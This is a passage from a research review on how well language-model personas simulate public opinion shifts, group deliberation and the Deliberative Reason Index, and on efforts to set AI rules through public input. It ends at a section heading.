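The first clear warning came from Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Democrats and 40 Republicans and then play them in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third speaker, told only "You are an American", showed the model's default position without an assigned party. Before the debate and after each round of replies, every speaker privately rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

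The default speaker's views hardly changed, and both partisans moved towards them. The default speaker leaned towards the Democrats on every issue except illegal immigration, so the Republicans' views shifted most. The partisans moved the same way when the researchers left the default speaker out, and even when two Republicans talked only to each other. Real people may do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an English experiment in which supporters of the same party became more polarised after discussing government policy together.

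The researchers tested whether the model's own leaning caused the drift by changing that leaning. They had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer 100 political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and then trained it on these 2,000 answers. The personas stayed the same, but all the speakers, including the Democrats, moved towards Republican positions. This is good evidence that the model's leaning caused the drift, although the models are now old and no real people held the same debates.

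### Do the personas influence one another?

A persona that changes sides during a debate may be responding to the other speakers or drifting for unrelated reasons. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the difference.

Researchers first checked whether their personas started with realistic opinions. They used 640 Korean personas, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on eight questions from national surveys about the environment and the low birth rate. With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the percentages for demographic groups were off by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as men and women, the simulation got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties.

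For the population as a whole, the average error was 31 points, compared with 9 points for guessing an even split on every question. The other five models were off by 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110 comparisons. The real surveys offered more than two options on most questions, but giving the personas the original questionnaires didn't help. In a smaller American test, 97% of GPT-6-sol's personas took a position on abortion that only 61% of real people took.

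Jang and colleagues held each debate among six personas, three on each side. Over three rounds, each persona read everything said so far and added two to four sentences. It also chose a side privately before the debate and after each round. The control was a "sealed monologue", in which the same personas spoke three times on the same question but saw only their own earlier statements. If the personas were persuading one another, the debates and monologues should have ended differently.

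The table shows the percentage choosing the first option with GPT-6-sol. Every room started at 50%.

| First option, and the alternative | Real survey | All 640 personas before any debate | After debate | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 42 | 33 |
| Adapting to climate change before expanding renewable energy | 70 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
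| Renewable-energy technology before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 25 | 24 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 93 | 97 |
| Tax breaks for families before cash | 56 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Easier housing loans before special access to new homes | 53 | 98 | 95 | 93 |

Debates and monologues produced nearly the same result, favoring the side that most personas had chosen before any debate. They differed by more than a few points only on the question about penalties. In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was less than half a persona per room. Asking the question again without letting the personas speak left the rooms close to an even split, so most of the movement seems to come from a persona's own statements. The other speakers had some effect on individual rooms, but it mostly cancelled out.

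Some rooms moved in a way that ordinary theories of social influence can't explain. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical account of group discussion, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions and that person's first opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = s × Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − s) × xᵢ(0)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j (the weights add up to 1), and s is how open person i is to influence, from 0 to 1. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so a group that starts out unanimous should keep its view. But when all six of GPT-6-luna's personas started out preferring a better curriculum, all six ended up preferring more childcare. Real groups can also abandon a shared view when they learn something new, but these personas had received no new information.

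*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar pattern, apparently on questions with correct answers. In some model families, the speakers moved towards an "anchor" outside the range of their starting opinions.

When Jang and colleagues added one line to the prompt reminding each persona of its own survey answer before it first spoke, the share changing sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%, depending on the model. A researcher could make the same simulated public look easy or almost impossible to persuade by leaving that line out or including it. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem, because other models rated debates in which nobody changed sides at least as highly as the rest on nearly every measure of quality.

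### The Shin-Kori reactors

In a 2017 deliberative poll, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys before receiving any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. The organisers have released individual records only for the first survey. Jang and colleagues used these records to build 498 personas for each model, matching the panel's mix of initial opinions, sex and age. Each persona consisted of a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party.

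The personas answered the question, read a short summary of each side's arguments, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
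| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The panel consistently favoured resuming construction, but every model ended with a majority for halting it. GPT-4.1-mini's majority was too narrow to distinguish from a tie. The models missed the panel's final figure by 10 to 29 points, whereas a forecast of no change in the panel's percentages would have missed it by about 2.

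The models were much better at ranking groups by support than they had been on the eight policy questions. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than 5 points, each model correctly identified the more supportive group in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. One possible reason is that these personas included a political party. The models' percentages within groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

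The panel's opinions look almost fixed in the table only because the percentages leave out undecided people, whose share of the panel fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. The undecided participants seem to have divided much as the others had, but without individual records we can't tell who moved where.

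This also makes the first comparison in the table unfair, because the personas had to choose a side, so a persona built from an undecided person counted towards the total even though the real person didn't. Jang and colleagues therefore asked a second version of the question that let personas reserve judgment. After the debate, the models' total variation distance from the panel's final answers was between 0.13 and 0.29. That is closer than assuming nobody changed their mind, which would have given 0.325. But guessing that the undecided would split like everyone else would have given only 0.035, and the sealed monologues did about as well as the debates.

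The simulated discussions were also much more limited than the real ones. Each group of six produced between 36 and 72 sentences, whereas the panel spent three days with experts, moderators and question-and-answer sessions. The personas read only one paragraph for each side, written by the researchers. In five of the six models, reading these paragraphs reduced support for resuming construction. The panel studied different materials, so real people might have reacted to these paragraphs in the same way. The test shows that this short procedure doesn't reproduce the results of the Shin-Kori poll, but a longer simulation with the original materials might do better.

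### Who made the argument, and did the models remember the result?

Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument affects how often personas switch sides. They showed each persona a statement that opposed its current position, keeping the wording the same but attributing it to another participant, an expert, the persona's own previous turn, or nobody. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of personas switched sides when the statement was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, 75% when it had no source, and 93% when it was attributed to the persona itself.

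In every model, attributing the statement to another participant made it less persuasive than leaving it unattributed. This is a serious problem for a simulated deliberation, which consists mostly of other participants' statements. But no real people took the test, and they might also trust a stranger less than an expert. The figure for the persona's "own" statement may not reflect persuasion, because the model may treat the statement as a record of which side the persona is on and stay consistent with it.

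The same explanation fits what happened when the researchers told each persona which side its real counterpart had first chosen. The models' final percentages moved closer to the panel's, but of the personas that had already chosen the other side after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% switched to the side they were told. The simulation became more accurate mainly because the researchers had supplied the real people's first choices, which were part of the answer.

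Memory of the real case doesn't seem to explain the models' errors. When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, but relying on that memory should have left their personas in favour of resuming. The researchers also repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name, "Garam units 1 and 2". This brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel and moved three further away. Final support for resuming among GPT-6-luna's personas fell from 45.0% to 18.7%.

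The real name may therefore have made some models look more accurate than they would be on an unfamiliar case. The control is imperfect because a model could still have recognised the case from the summaries, which mentioned the 2016 earthquake in Gyeongju and the real construction costs.

### Simulated voters read the Dallas briefing

Wali and Tayyab used personas of the 526 participants in America in One Room to test whether models change their answers in the right direction. Each persona answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10, read briefing material on the issues, and answered again without seeing its earlier answers. The main result concerns five statements about supporters of the other party ("those people"), such as that they "are not thinking clearly".

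Among the real participants, average agreement with the five statements fell by 0.21 points after the weekend, which Wali and Tayyab treat as a fall in hostility. Among GPT-5.1's personas, agreement rose by 0.50 points, with increases among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Agreement fell five to seven times as much as in the human data for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.04), Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.36) and Llama 3.3 70B (1.42), and barely changed for DeepSeek V3.

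However, one of the five statements is a compliment: that those people "have good reasons" for their views. Real participants' agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which means less hostility, but the average counts it as more. Reversing the scale for that statement gives a fairer measure of hostility:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants | 6.43 | 5.82 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.87 | 5.40 | +0.53 |
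| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.19 | 4.88 | −1.31 |

With this correction, the human change is about three times as large, and Gemini overshoots it by a factor of about 2 instead of 6.5. The overshoots by Claude and Llama would almost certainly shrink too. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, but its final level of hostility is closer to the real one than Gemini's because its personas started out far less hostile than real people. A test of final opinions alone would therefore have ranked GPT-5.1 above Gemini.

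Three of the models answered as only 100 personas each, but this is a minor weakness because the results are precise enough to rule out chance as the cause of the large shifts. A bigger weakness is that there were only five statements, two of which account for nearly 80% of the corrected human change. Agreement that the other side "just don't know enough" didn't change at all.

An unclear question may also explain much of the reported overshoot. People taking the original survey could tell from the context who "those people" were, but the prompt didn't identify them. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party, Gemini's shift among Democrats and Republicans shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34, not far from the human result. GPT-5.1's rise also shrank, to 0.24.

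### The irrelevant briefing and "self-sycophancy"

To test whether the political content caused these shifts, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. With these articles, agreement with the five statements fell by 0.75 points for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's increase in hostility.

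This test also shows that a model can change its answers a lot after reading something that has no bearing on the question. Subtracting this effect, as with a control group, gives a better estimate of what the political briefing did:

GPT-5.1: 0.50 − (−0.75) = +1.25 points

Gemini: −1.36 − (−0.75) = −0.61 points

By this estimate, the arguments in the briefing caused less than half of Gemini's original shift. Anyone simulating the effect of a message should therefore also show the personas an irrelevant text of the same length.

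Wali and Tayyab call the underlying problem "self-sycophancy". Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user. In self-sycophancy, a model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information it receives. For example, when a simulated Republican reads balanced arguments about immigration, the political subject prompts the model to produce the hostility it associates with partisans.

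The evidence for this explanation is mixed. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five hostility statements but only 12 of the 47 policy questions. This fits the idea that stereotypes matter most when a question is about the other party. When the statements named the persona's own party, GPT-5.1's agreement fell by 1.09, so its personas became less hostile to their own party.

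Gemini fits less well. Its agreement with the statements about the persona's own party rose by 0.42, which Wali and Tayyab describe as favouritism even though four of the five statements are critical. Real participants never answered this version, so there is no human result to compare it with. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they can't tell from the models' answers alone whether self-sycophancy is a distinct process or just a set of associations learned in training.

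### What would people have done with the briefing alone?

The real participants in Dallas also spent a weekend talking to one another and questioning experts, while most of the simulated ones only read. Information without discussion tends to change opinions little, and Fishkin and colleagues expected that it could even "backfire" among strong partisans, making them more certain of their views. If so, DeepSeek's lack of change, or even GPT-5.1's increase in hostility, might be closer to how people would react to the briefing alone. Backfiring seems rare, though. Wali and Tayyab cite a study of 52 issues and 10,100 people that found almost none.

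Adding statements from other simulated participants reduced GPT-5.1's rise from 0.50 to 0.17 but nearly tripled Gemini's fall. Having Gemini reason before answering didn't fix its overshoot either. Researchers could easily collect the missing human comparison by giving the same briefing to people who don't take part in any discussion.

The net change in real participants' answers to the five statements was small, but individual answers moved by an average of 2.09 points in either direction. Some of this movement is probably because people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time. DeepSeek's answers changed by less than one point in 97% of cases, compared with about 25% for people. Even if its average were right for people who only read the briefing, it would understate how many of them change their answers.

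### Giving people and models the same task

Two other studies avoid the problem of unequal treatment. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read three Reddit comments on each of three topics: a universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. People gave their opinion on a five-point scale before and after reading. Six models then answered as each person after reading the same comments.

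Given a person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in their final answers, but individual answers were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by less. When the models had to infer starting opinions from demographics and personality, all six failed to reproduce either the starting or the final opinions. Adding demographics and personality to the real starting opinion made no consistent difference.

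This creates a problem for simulations with several rounds. Even if the first round starts with real opinions, each later round starts with the simulated opinions from the round before, so errors are likely to build up. Pohl and colleagues call this "simulation drift".

The models also failed to predict which comments a person would find convincing. Their rankings had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04 to 0.02 across the six models). People disagreed with one another about which comments were best, while each model tended to rank the same ones highest whatever persona it was given. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) likewise found only slight agreement between models and people on whether an argument would change someone's mind.

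Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, compared whole human discussions with simulated ones. They recorded 697 groups of four Americans discussing 107 controversial statements, including "Euthanasia can be justified." Each person chatted with the other three in turn, for four minutes at a time, and privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6 before and after the chats. The researchers then built a digital twin of each person from their demographics, first opinion and reasons, and had the twins hold the same discussions.

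The twins agreed with one another too quickly. The standard deviation of private opinions fell by an average of 0.10 in the real groups and 0.34 among twins that used Llama-3.1-8B. One person who firmly distrusted the mainstream news kept that view throughout, while their twin announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that twins respond too strongly to their partners, because the twins moved further towards a partner's opinion than people did. This seems to conflict with the Korean finding that personas hardly need a partner to change their opinions. But both results could occur if every twin drifts towards the same position regardless of what it hears, since twins that start far from that position will usually move towards their partners too. Testing the same twins in a sealed monologue would show how much of the movement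 is a response to the partner.

Chuang and colleagues improved the Llama model's simulations considerably by fine-tuning it on real messages and opinions from 565 of the groups. After this training, the fall in standard deviation among its twins in other groups was 0.06, much closer to the 0.10 seen in humans. Fine-tuning also helped on topics kept out of the training data. The trained twins still made errors about how individuals' opinions changed, especially their private ones. They also made larger errors when continuing from their own simulated conversation than when reading the real one.

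## Do groups of models reason as citizens' assemblies do?

A citizens' assembly should help its members work out together which reasons matter and what follows from them, not just change their minds. In a test of 1,980 simulated deliberations, groups of language models held discussions that a scoring program rated about as highly as human ones. But discussion did little to align the models' reasons with their policy choices, and on some ethical questions it made them less aligned. The groups consisted mostly of near-identical agents, so it is hard to tell whether they reasoned badly or had too few differences to discuss.

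### Disagreeing for reasons both sides understand

Political theorists say people have meta-consensus when they agree on which considerations bear on a decision and how, even if they never agree on what to do. For example, one person might oppose nuclear power because she fears accidents more than extra global warming, while another supports it because he fears warming more. They have meta-consensus if both accept that the decision depends on comparing those two risks, and each can see that they would change sides if they shared the other's fears.

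If a group has reached meta-consensus, any two members should agree about as much on the policies as they do on the reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how closely the group's survey answers fit this pattern.

### How the index works

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey behind the index. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements taken from public debate, then rank a list of policies, usually fewer than ten. In an Australian citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest, one statement was that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and another was that the road had the benefit of giving quick access to remote areas. The five policies ranged from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it.

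For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similarly the two rated the statements and how similarly they ranked the policies. Both figures are rank correlations, from −1 to 1. The index is

DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |correlation on reasons − correlation on policies|,

where n is the number of pairs and the sum runs over all of them. Three people form three pairs:

| Pair | Correlation on reasons | Correlation on policies | Gap |
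|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B and C | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The gaps add up to 0.6, so the DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. A score of 1 means there are no gaps, and a score of 0 means the average gap is 0.5. Scores can also be negative.

B and C lower the group's score most because they disagree more about the reasons than about the policies. If their correlation on policies fell to −0.4, they would disagree more about what to do, but the group's score would rise to 0.87, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more agreement.

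### What happens when people deliberate

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 forums in Western countries, each lasting one to four days. It rose in 16 of them. The average of their results for each forum rose from about 0.30 before deliberation to 0.45 afterwards. The index rose most in the 12-member rainforest jury, from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think that misleading campaign claims had obscured how much the jury members already agreed about the issue.

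Gains were larger when forum organisers began with activities that built trust and, in the more thorough versions, had participants write their own rules for the discussion. This helped most on complex issues. Participants' age, gender and education made little difference.

Only two of the topics had a control group that answered the surveys without deliberating. In Uppsala, Sweden, the index rose by 0.19 and 0.24 in two deliberating groups and fell by 0.12 in the control group. In an Australian jury on editing human genes, it rose by 0.13, compared with 0.02 in the control group. These results support the claim that deliberation causes the gains, but the groups were small, with 17 to 26 respondents each. Across all 19 forums, only 387 of the 722 participants gave usable answers to both surveys.

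### Individual models compared with people who have deliberated

In 2025, Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri compared the survey answers of 54 language models with those of 526 people who had already deliberated, using the same surveys across 24 cases. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports average scores of 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the people. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. They clearly outperformed 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average. Newer, larger and reasoning models had no consistent advantage.

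This test measures how well a model's answers fit the pattern in a particular human group. The people had developed that pattern over days of deliberation, whereas the models had read neither the briefings nor the discussions. The difference of 0.16 is about as large as the average gain from deliberation in the 19 forums, so the models might have compared better with people who hadn't deliberated yet.

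Veri and Niemeyer, in *Triage Against the Machine*, made a similar comparison on the regulation of human genome editing, which they chose because both the science and the range of arguments are complex. They conclude that AI does well on specific matters but fails dramatically to match human deliberation, either because it doesn't anticipate the group's shared way of connecting reasons to policies or because it doesn't consider everything relevant. Their conference abstract gives no figures. The human benchmark for this topic also needs careful interpretation. The Australian jury finished at 0.47, but the control group, which never deliberated, finished at 0.45 because it had started higher.

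### DelibSim: discussions among five agents

A citizens' assembly reasons as a group, so a closer test lets the models talk to one another. *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) presents DelibSim, a program in which five agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly, such as climate policy, health care or bioethics. They speak in random order over two rounds, and each sees everything said so far. Each agent answers the DRI survey before and after the discussion.

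Flechtner ran DelibSim on 12 topics with 11 model configurations. Nine used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, for all five agents, and the other two mixed models from different companies. In one condition, the agents were told only to deliberate. In another, they were also told to give reasons, consider other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. In the third, they repeated the survey without a discussion. With five runs of each combination, there were 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included a discussion.

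The table compares the models' results with people's. The models' quality score covers both discussion prompts, and their other figures cover only the more detailed one.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of answers before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The quality scores come from AQuA, a program that rates qualities such as respect, justification and engagement with other speakers. The human score is from Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, so the people and the models weren't discussing the same topics. Flechtner also notes that quality varied much less among the models, with a standard deviation of about 0.12 compared with 0.43 among the people. But each of the models' scores covers a session of ten contributions. If the 910 human scores are for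 single contributions, averaging them in groups of ten would reduce their standard deviation to about 0.14, and most of the difference would disappear.

The models' average gain in DRI was less than a third of the human gain, and it was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.076. The human interval, 0.026 to 0.196, overlaps considerably with it because there were only 12 topics, so the evidence that the models gained less than people is weaker than the two averages suggest.

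The results differed greatly between topics. The models' largest gain, about 0.24, was on whether to replace an old bridge in Fremantle, Australia, while the human forum on the bridge gained only 0.13. But the models' scores fell on Swiss health-care reform and on begging in Uppsala, though the human groups on both topics had improved. Flechtner concludes that models do better on concrete local questions than on ethically contested ones, but treats the results for single topics as only suggestive. The conclusion is plausible, but the bridge also raised questions of value, since some residents saw it as irreplaceable heritage.

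Diversity here is the average distance between two participants' full sets of survey answers, with the answers to each question put on a common scale. The models started out about a third as diverse as people. People's answers became more alike during deliberation, while the models' answers moved slightly apart. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to disagree, they were usually elaborating different parts of the same position.

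### Giving the agents different views

An obvious remedy is to give each agent a different viewpoint. Flechtner tried this in a pilot of 60 deliberations, with two models and three topics: the Fremantle bridge, Swiss health care and Australian energy policy. A program sorted the real participants into five clusters by how they had rated the statements before deliberating. A language model then described each cluster's outlook in a paragraph, without mentioning age, occupation or other personal details. A second model had to be able to infer the cluster's main opinions from that paragraph alone. Each of the five agents received one of these paragraphs as its persona.

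The personas raised starting diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human level of 18.8, but the DRI did not improve. The estimated effect was −0.058, which could easily be due to chance.

Agreement also changed differently among the agents than among people. Among people on these three topics, the average correlation on reasons rose by 0.077 and the correlation on policies by 0.104. Among the agents, the correlation on reasons rose by 0.066, while the correlation on policies barely changed (−0.008). Flechtner interprets this as a reversal of the human process, with agents adjusting their reasons to fit their policies rather than their policies to fit their reasons. The figures show that the agents' reasons became more alike, but not that each agent's reasons came to fit its policies better.

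The prompt may explain part of the result. It included an instruction for the agents to adopt their viewpoint consistently in both the discussion and the surveys, which discourages them from changing their minds. In the Korean debates described earlier, a single reminder of a persona's first answer greatly affected how many changed sides. The personas also gave rare views too much weight. One of the energy clusters contained a single person and another contained 14, yet each became one of the five agents. This may be why the simulated groups were more diverse than the real ones.

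In *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, Veri proposes a related test of whether models based on real participants' viewpoints reproduce those participants' patterns of reasoning and argument.

### What the index can miss

A high DRI shows that a group's policy preferences are consistent with its reasons, not that its beliefs are true or its reasons good. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous and therefore opposes it, the group can score 1. The score also doesn't depend on which policy the group prefers, so a simulated assembly could match a real one's DRI exactly and recommend the opposite policy. A pollster would still have to compare the policy rankings.

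Conformity can also raise the score. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that social pressure would normally lower it by making people agree on policies without agreeing on reasons, though they concede that pressure to agree on both would raise it. They think this is unlikely in their human forums because participants answered in private and even pairs who still disagreed became more consistent. But agents that share the same training can give similar answers without social pressure.

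Five identical agents would score 1 before any discussion, because every pair would have a correlation of 1 on both reasons and policies, and discussion could not raise that score. A small gain among similar agents could therefore mean that they failed to take in one another's reasons, or that they already shared most of them. Flechtner accepts that the second explanation is possible, but argues that a shared understanding has less democratic value when nobody had to reconcile different views to reach it. That is a reasonable objection to letting models replace an assembly, but it isn't evidence that they reason badly. Comparing the groups' starting scores as well as their gains would help to separate the two explanations.

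Because the list of policies is short, a small difference in ranking can also sharply lower the score of agents that are almost identical. Suppose two agents rate every statement identically and rank five policies in the same order, except that one swaps its first and third choices. Their correlation on policies would be 0.6 instead of 1, and a group consisting only of such pairs would score 0.2. The models' average gain of 0.029 corresponds to narrowing the gap between the correlations on statements and policies by only about 0.015. A few arbitrary differences in ranking could easily hide or produce a gain that small in a single group, although averaging many runs reduces the problem.

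Even random answers can earn a positive score. If people rated 30 statements and ranked eight policies at random, both correlations would usually be close to zero, so the gaps between them would be fairly small. By a rough calculation, the group would score about 0.3, or about 0.1 with five policies. Scores from different surveys are therefore hard to compare, as Niemeyer and colleagues also warn. *Methods for Deliberation Analysis*, by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, provides software that tests for this by shuffling the data thousands of times to show how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. The software also offers an "adjusted" formula as well as the original one, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which formula each used.

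### Are five agents a fair match for an assembly?

DelibSim's agents made two contributions each, while members of the human forums spent at least a day together, with facilitators, balanced information and advocates for different sides. Longer forums didn't produce larger gains than shorter ones, so time alone may not explain the difference. The models also lacked an equivalent of the group-building activities that helped people most. The more detailed prompt gave them rules for good discussion, whereas the most successful human groups wrote their own.

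The diversity comparison is even less fair. Organisers choose assembly members by lot so that they will differ. In most of Flechtner's groups, all five agents were the same model with the same instructions, and the setting that controls randomness was at zero, so similar answers were likely. Mixing models from different companies raised starting diversity only to about 9.5, which is better evidence that current models have similar views. The later increase in diversity is less informative, because agents that start almost alike have little room to converge.

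Flechtner argues that a group must pass tests of discussion quality, gain in DRI and diversity before it can be said to deliberate. By that standard, three of the 19 human forums would also fail, because their DRI fell. A group of like-minded people would fail on diversity however well they reasoned. The standard is more useful for deciding whether a simulated assembly can stand in for a real one, since a real assembly needs to both hold a range of views and be able to work through them.

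A fairer test of reasoning would give groups of five people the same two rounds of typed messages, with no briefing or facilitator. If their DRI also barely rose, the short format would be a likely cause of the models' small gains. The agents' transcripts were scored as respectful and well argued when the agents had few differences to reconcile, so high quality scores are not evidence that agents have reconciled different views.

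### How independent is the evidence?

Most of this work comes from a small group of researchers. Niemeyer and Veri developed the index, and Veri worked on both comparisons between individual models and people. Kreia Umbelino, Veri and Flechtner all have ties to the Centre for Democracy Aarau in Switzerland, where Flechtner is working on automating the index, according to the University of Zurich staff profile *Maurice Flechtner*. The centre's project description, *Triage against the Machine*, lists as one expected outcome that models may struggle to match human deliberative reasoning. Researchers normally state their expectations in advance, but doing so makes replication by people who don't share those expectations more valuable.

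There is also less evidence than the number of papers suggests. *The Deliberative Deficit*, *Can LLMs deliberate?* and an earlier conference paper, *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (Flechtner, 2026), all draw on the same 1,980 runs. The studies also reuse surveys from many of the same forums, so their human data overlap.

*Towards Deliberating Agents* (2024) instead proposes an index that combines the quality of the discussion with how believable the agents are. The index can't confirm Flechtner's main result, that good discussion and shared reasoning don't always occur together. But other teams could check that result fairly easily, because Flechtner has released the simulation code and Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software includes the human answers from all 24 cases.

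## Can a simulated assembly set the values of an AI system?

Researchers have trained a model to copy the votes of a simulated assembly, and the training changed the model's preferences. But they tested only whether the model agreed with the simulated votes, so nobody knows whether its new preferences are closer to those of a real assembly.

### Why developers want a public standard

If a user asks whether the law should allow assisted dying, a chatbot could argue for one side, set out both or decline to answer. People disagree about which of these is best, as well as about assisted dying itself. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), making models more intelligent won't settle such matters, because intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another. OpenAI therefore publishes the Model Spec, the rules it wants its models to follow, so that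 outsiders can criticise the rules and tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake.

But publishing the rules doesn't settle who should write them. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 43% trusted independent experts.

A developer that wants a standard from outside the company can ask real people how a model should behave, check whether talking to the model changes people's opinions the way real deliberation does, or simulate the people, which is the cheapest option.

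### Asking real people

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive proposals, 275 remained.

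A program then sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each proposal's score was

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A proposal supported by everyone in one group but only half of the other scores 0.50, however large the first group is. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the list Anthropic was using for its models. About half the ideas appeared in both lists. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, for example for people with disabilities.

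Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their list of rules. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. But on OpinionQA, the set of Pew survey questions, its answers were 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

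So the public's rules seem to have made the model's answers less like the public's own. This can happen because people may want a chatbot to be impartial about issues on which they take sides. A poll about assisted dying, real or simulated, therefore can't show how people want a chatbot to discuss the subject.

The scoring method also favours rules that almost nobody objects to, so it leaves out the most divisive proposals. When two of the chosen rules conflict, the model has to prioritise one. The researchers had no direct way to measure how well the model followed its rules.

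OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI decided internally which of the resulting proposals to adopt, and didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

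The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good response to each prompt. For a question about universal basic income, they wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested these criteria on new responses with 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original exercise. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore predict a crowd's preferences better than an individual's.

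Unlike these exercises, a deliberative poll in November 2025 had participants discuss the questions with one another. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, considered AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but less so if the user had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they also wanted agents to suit their culture, but preferred agents to ask about it rather than guess from a user's location or language. These are considered judgments about how a product should work, and they offer little guidance on how a model should handle abortion or euthanasia, although a company could use the same method for those topics.

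### Comparing a model's influence with deliberation

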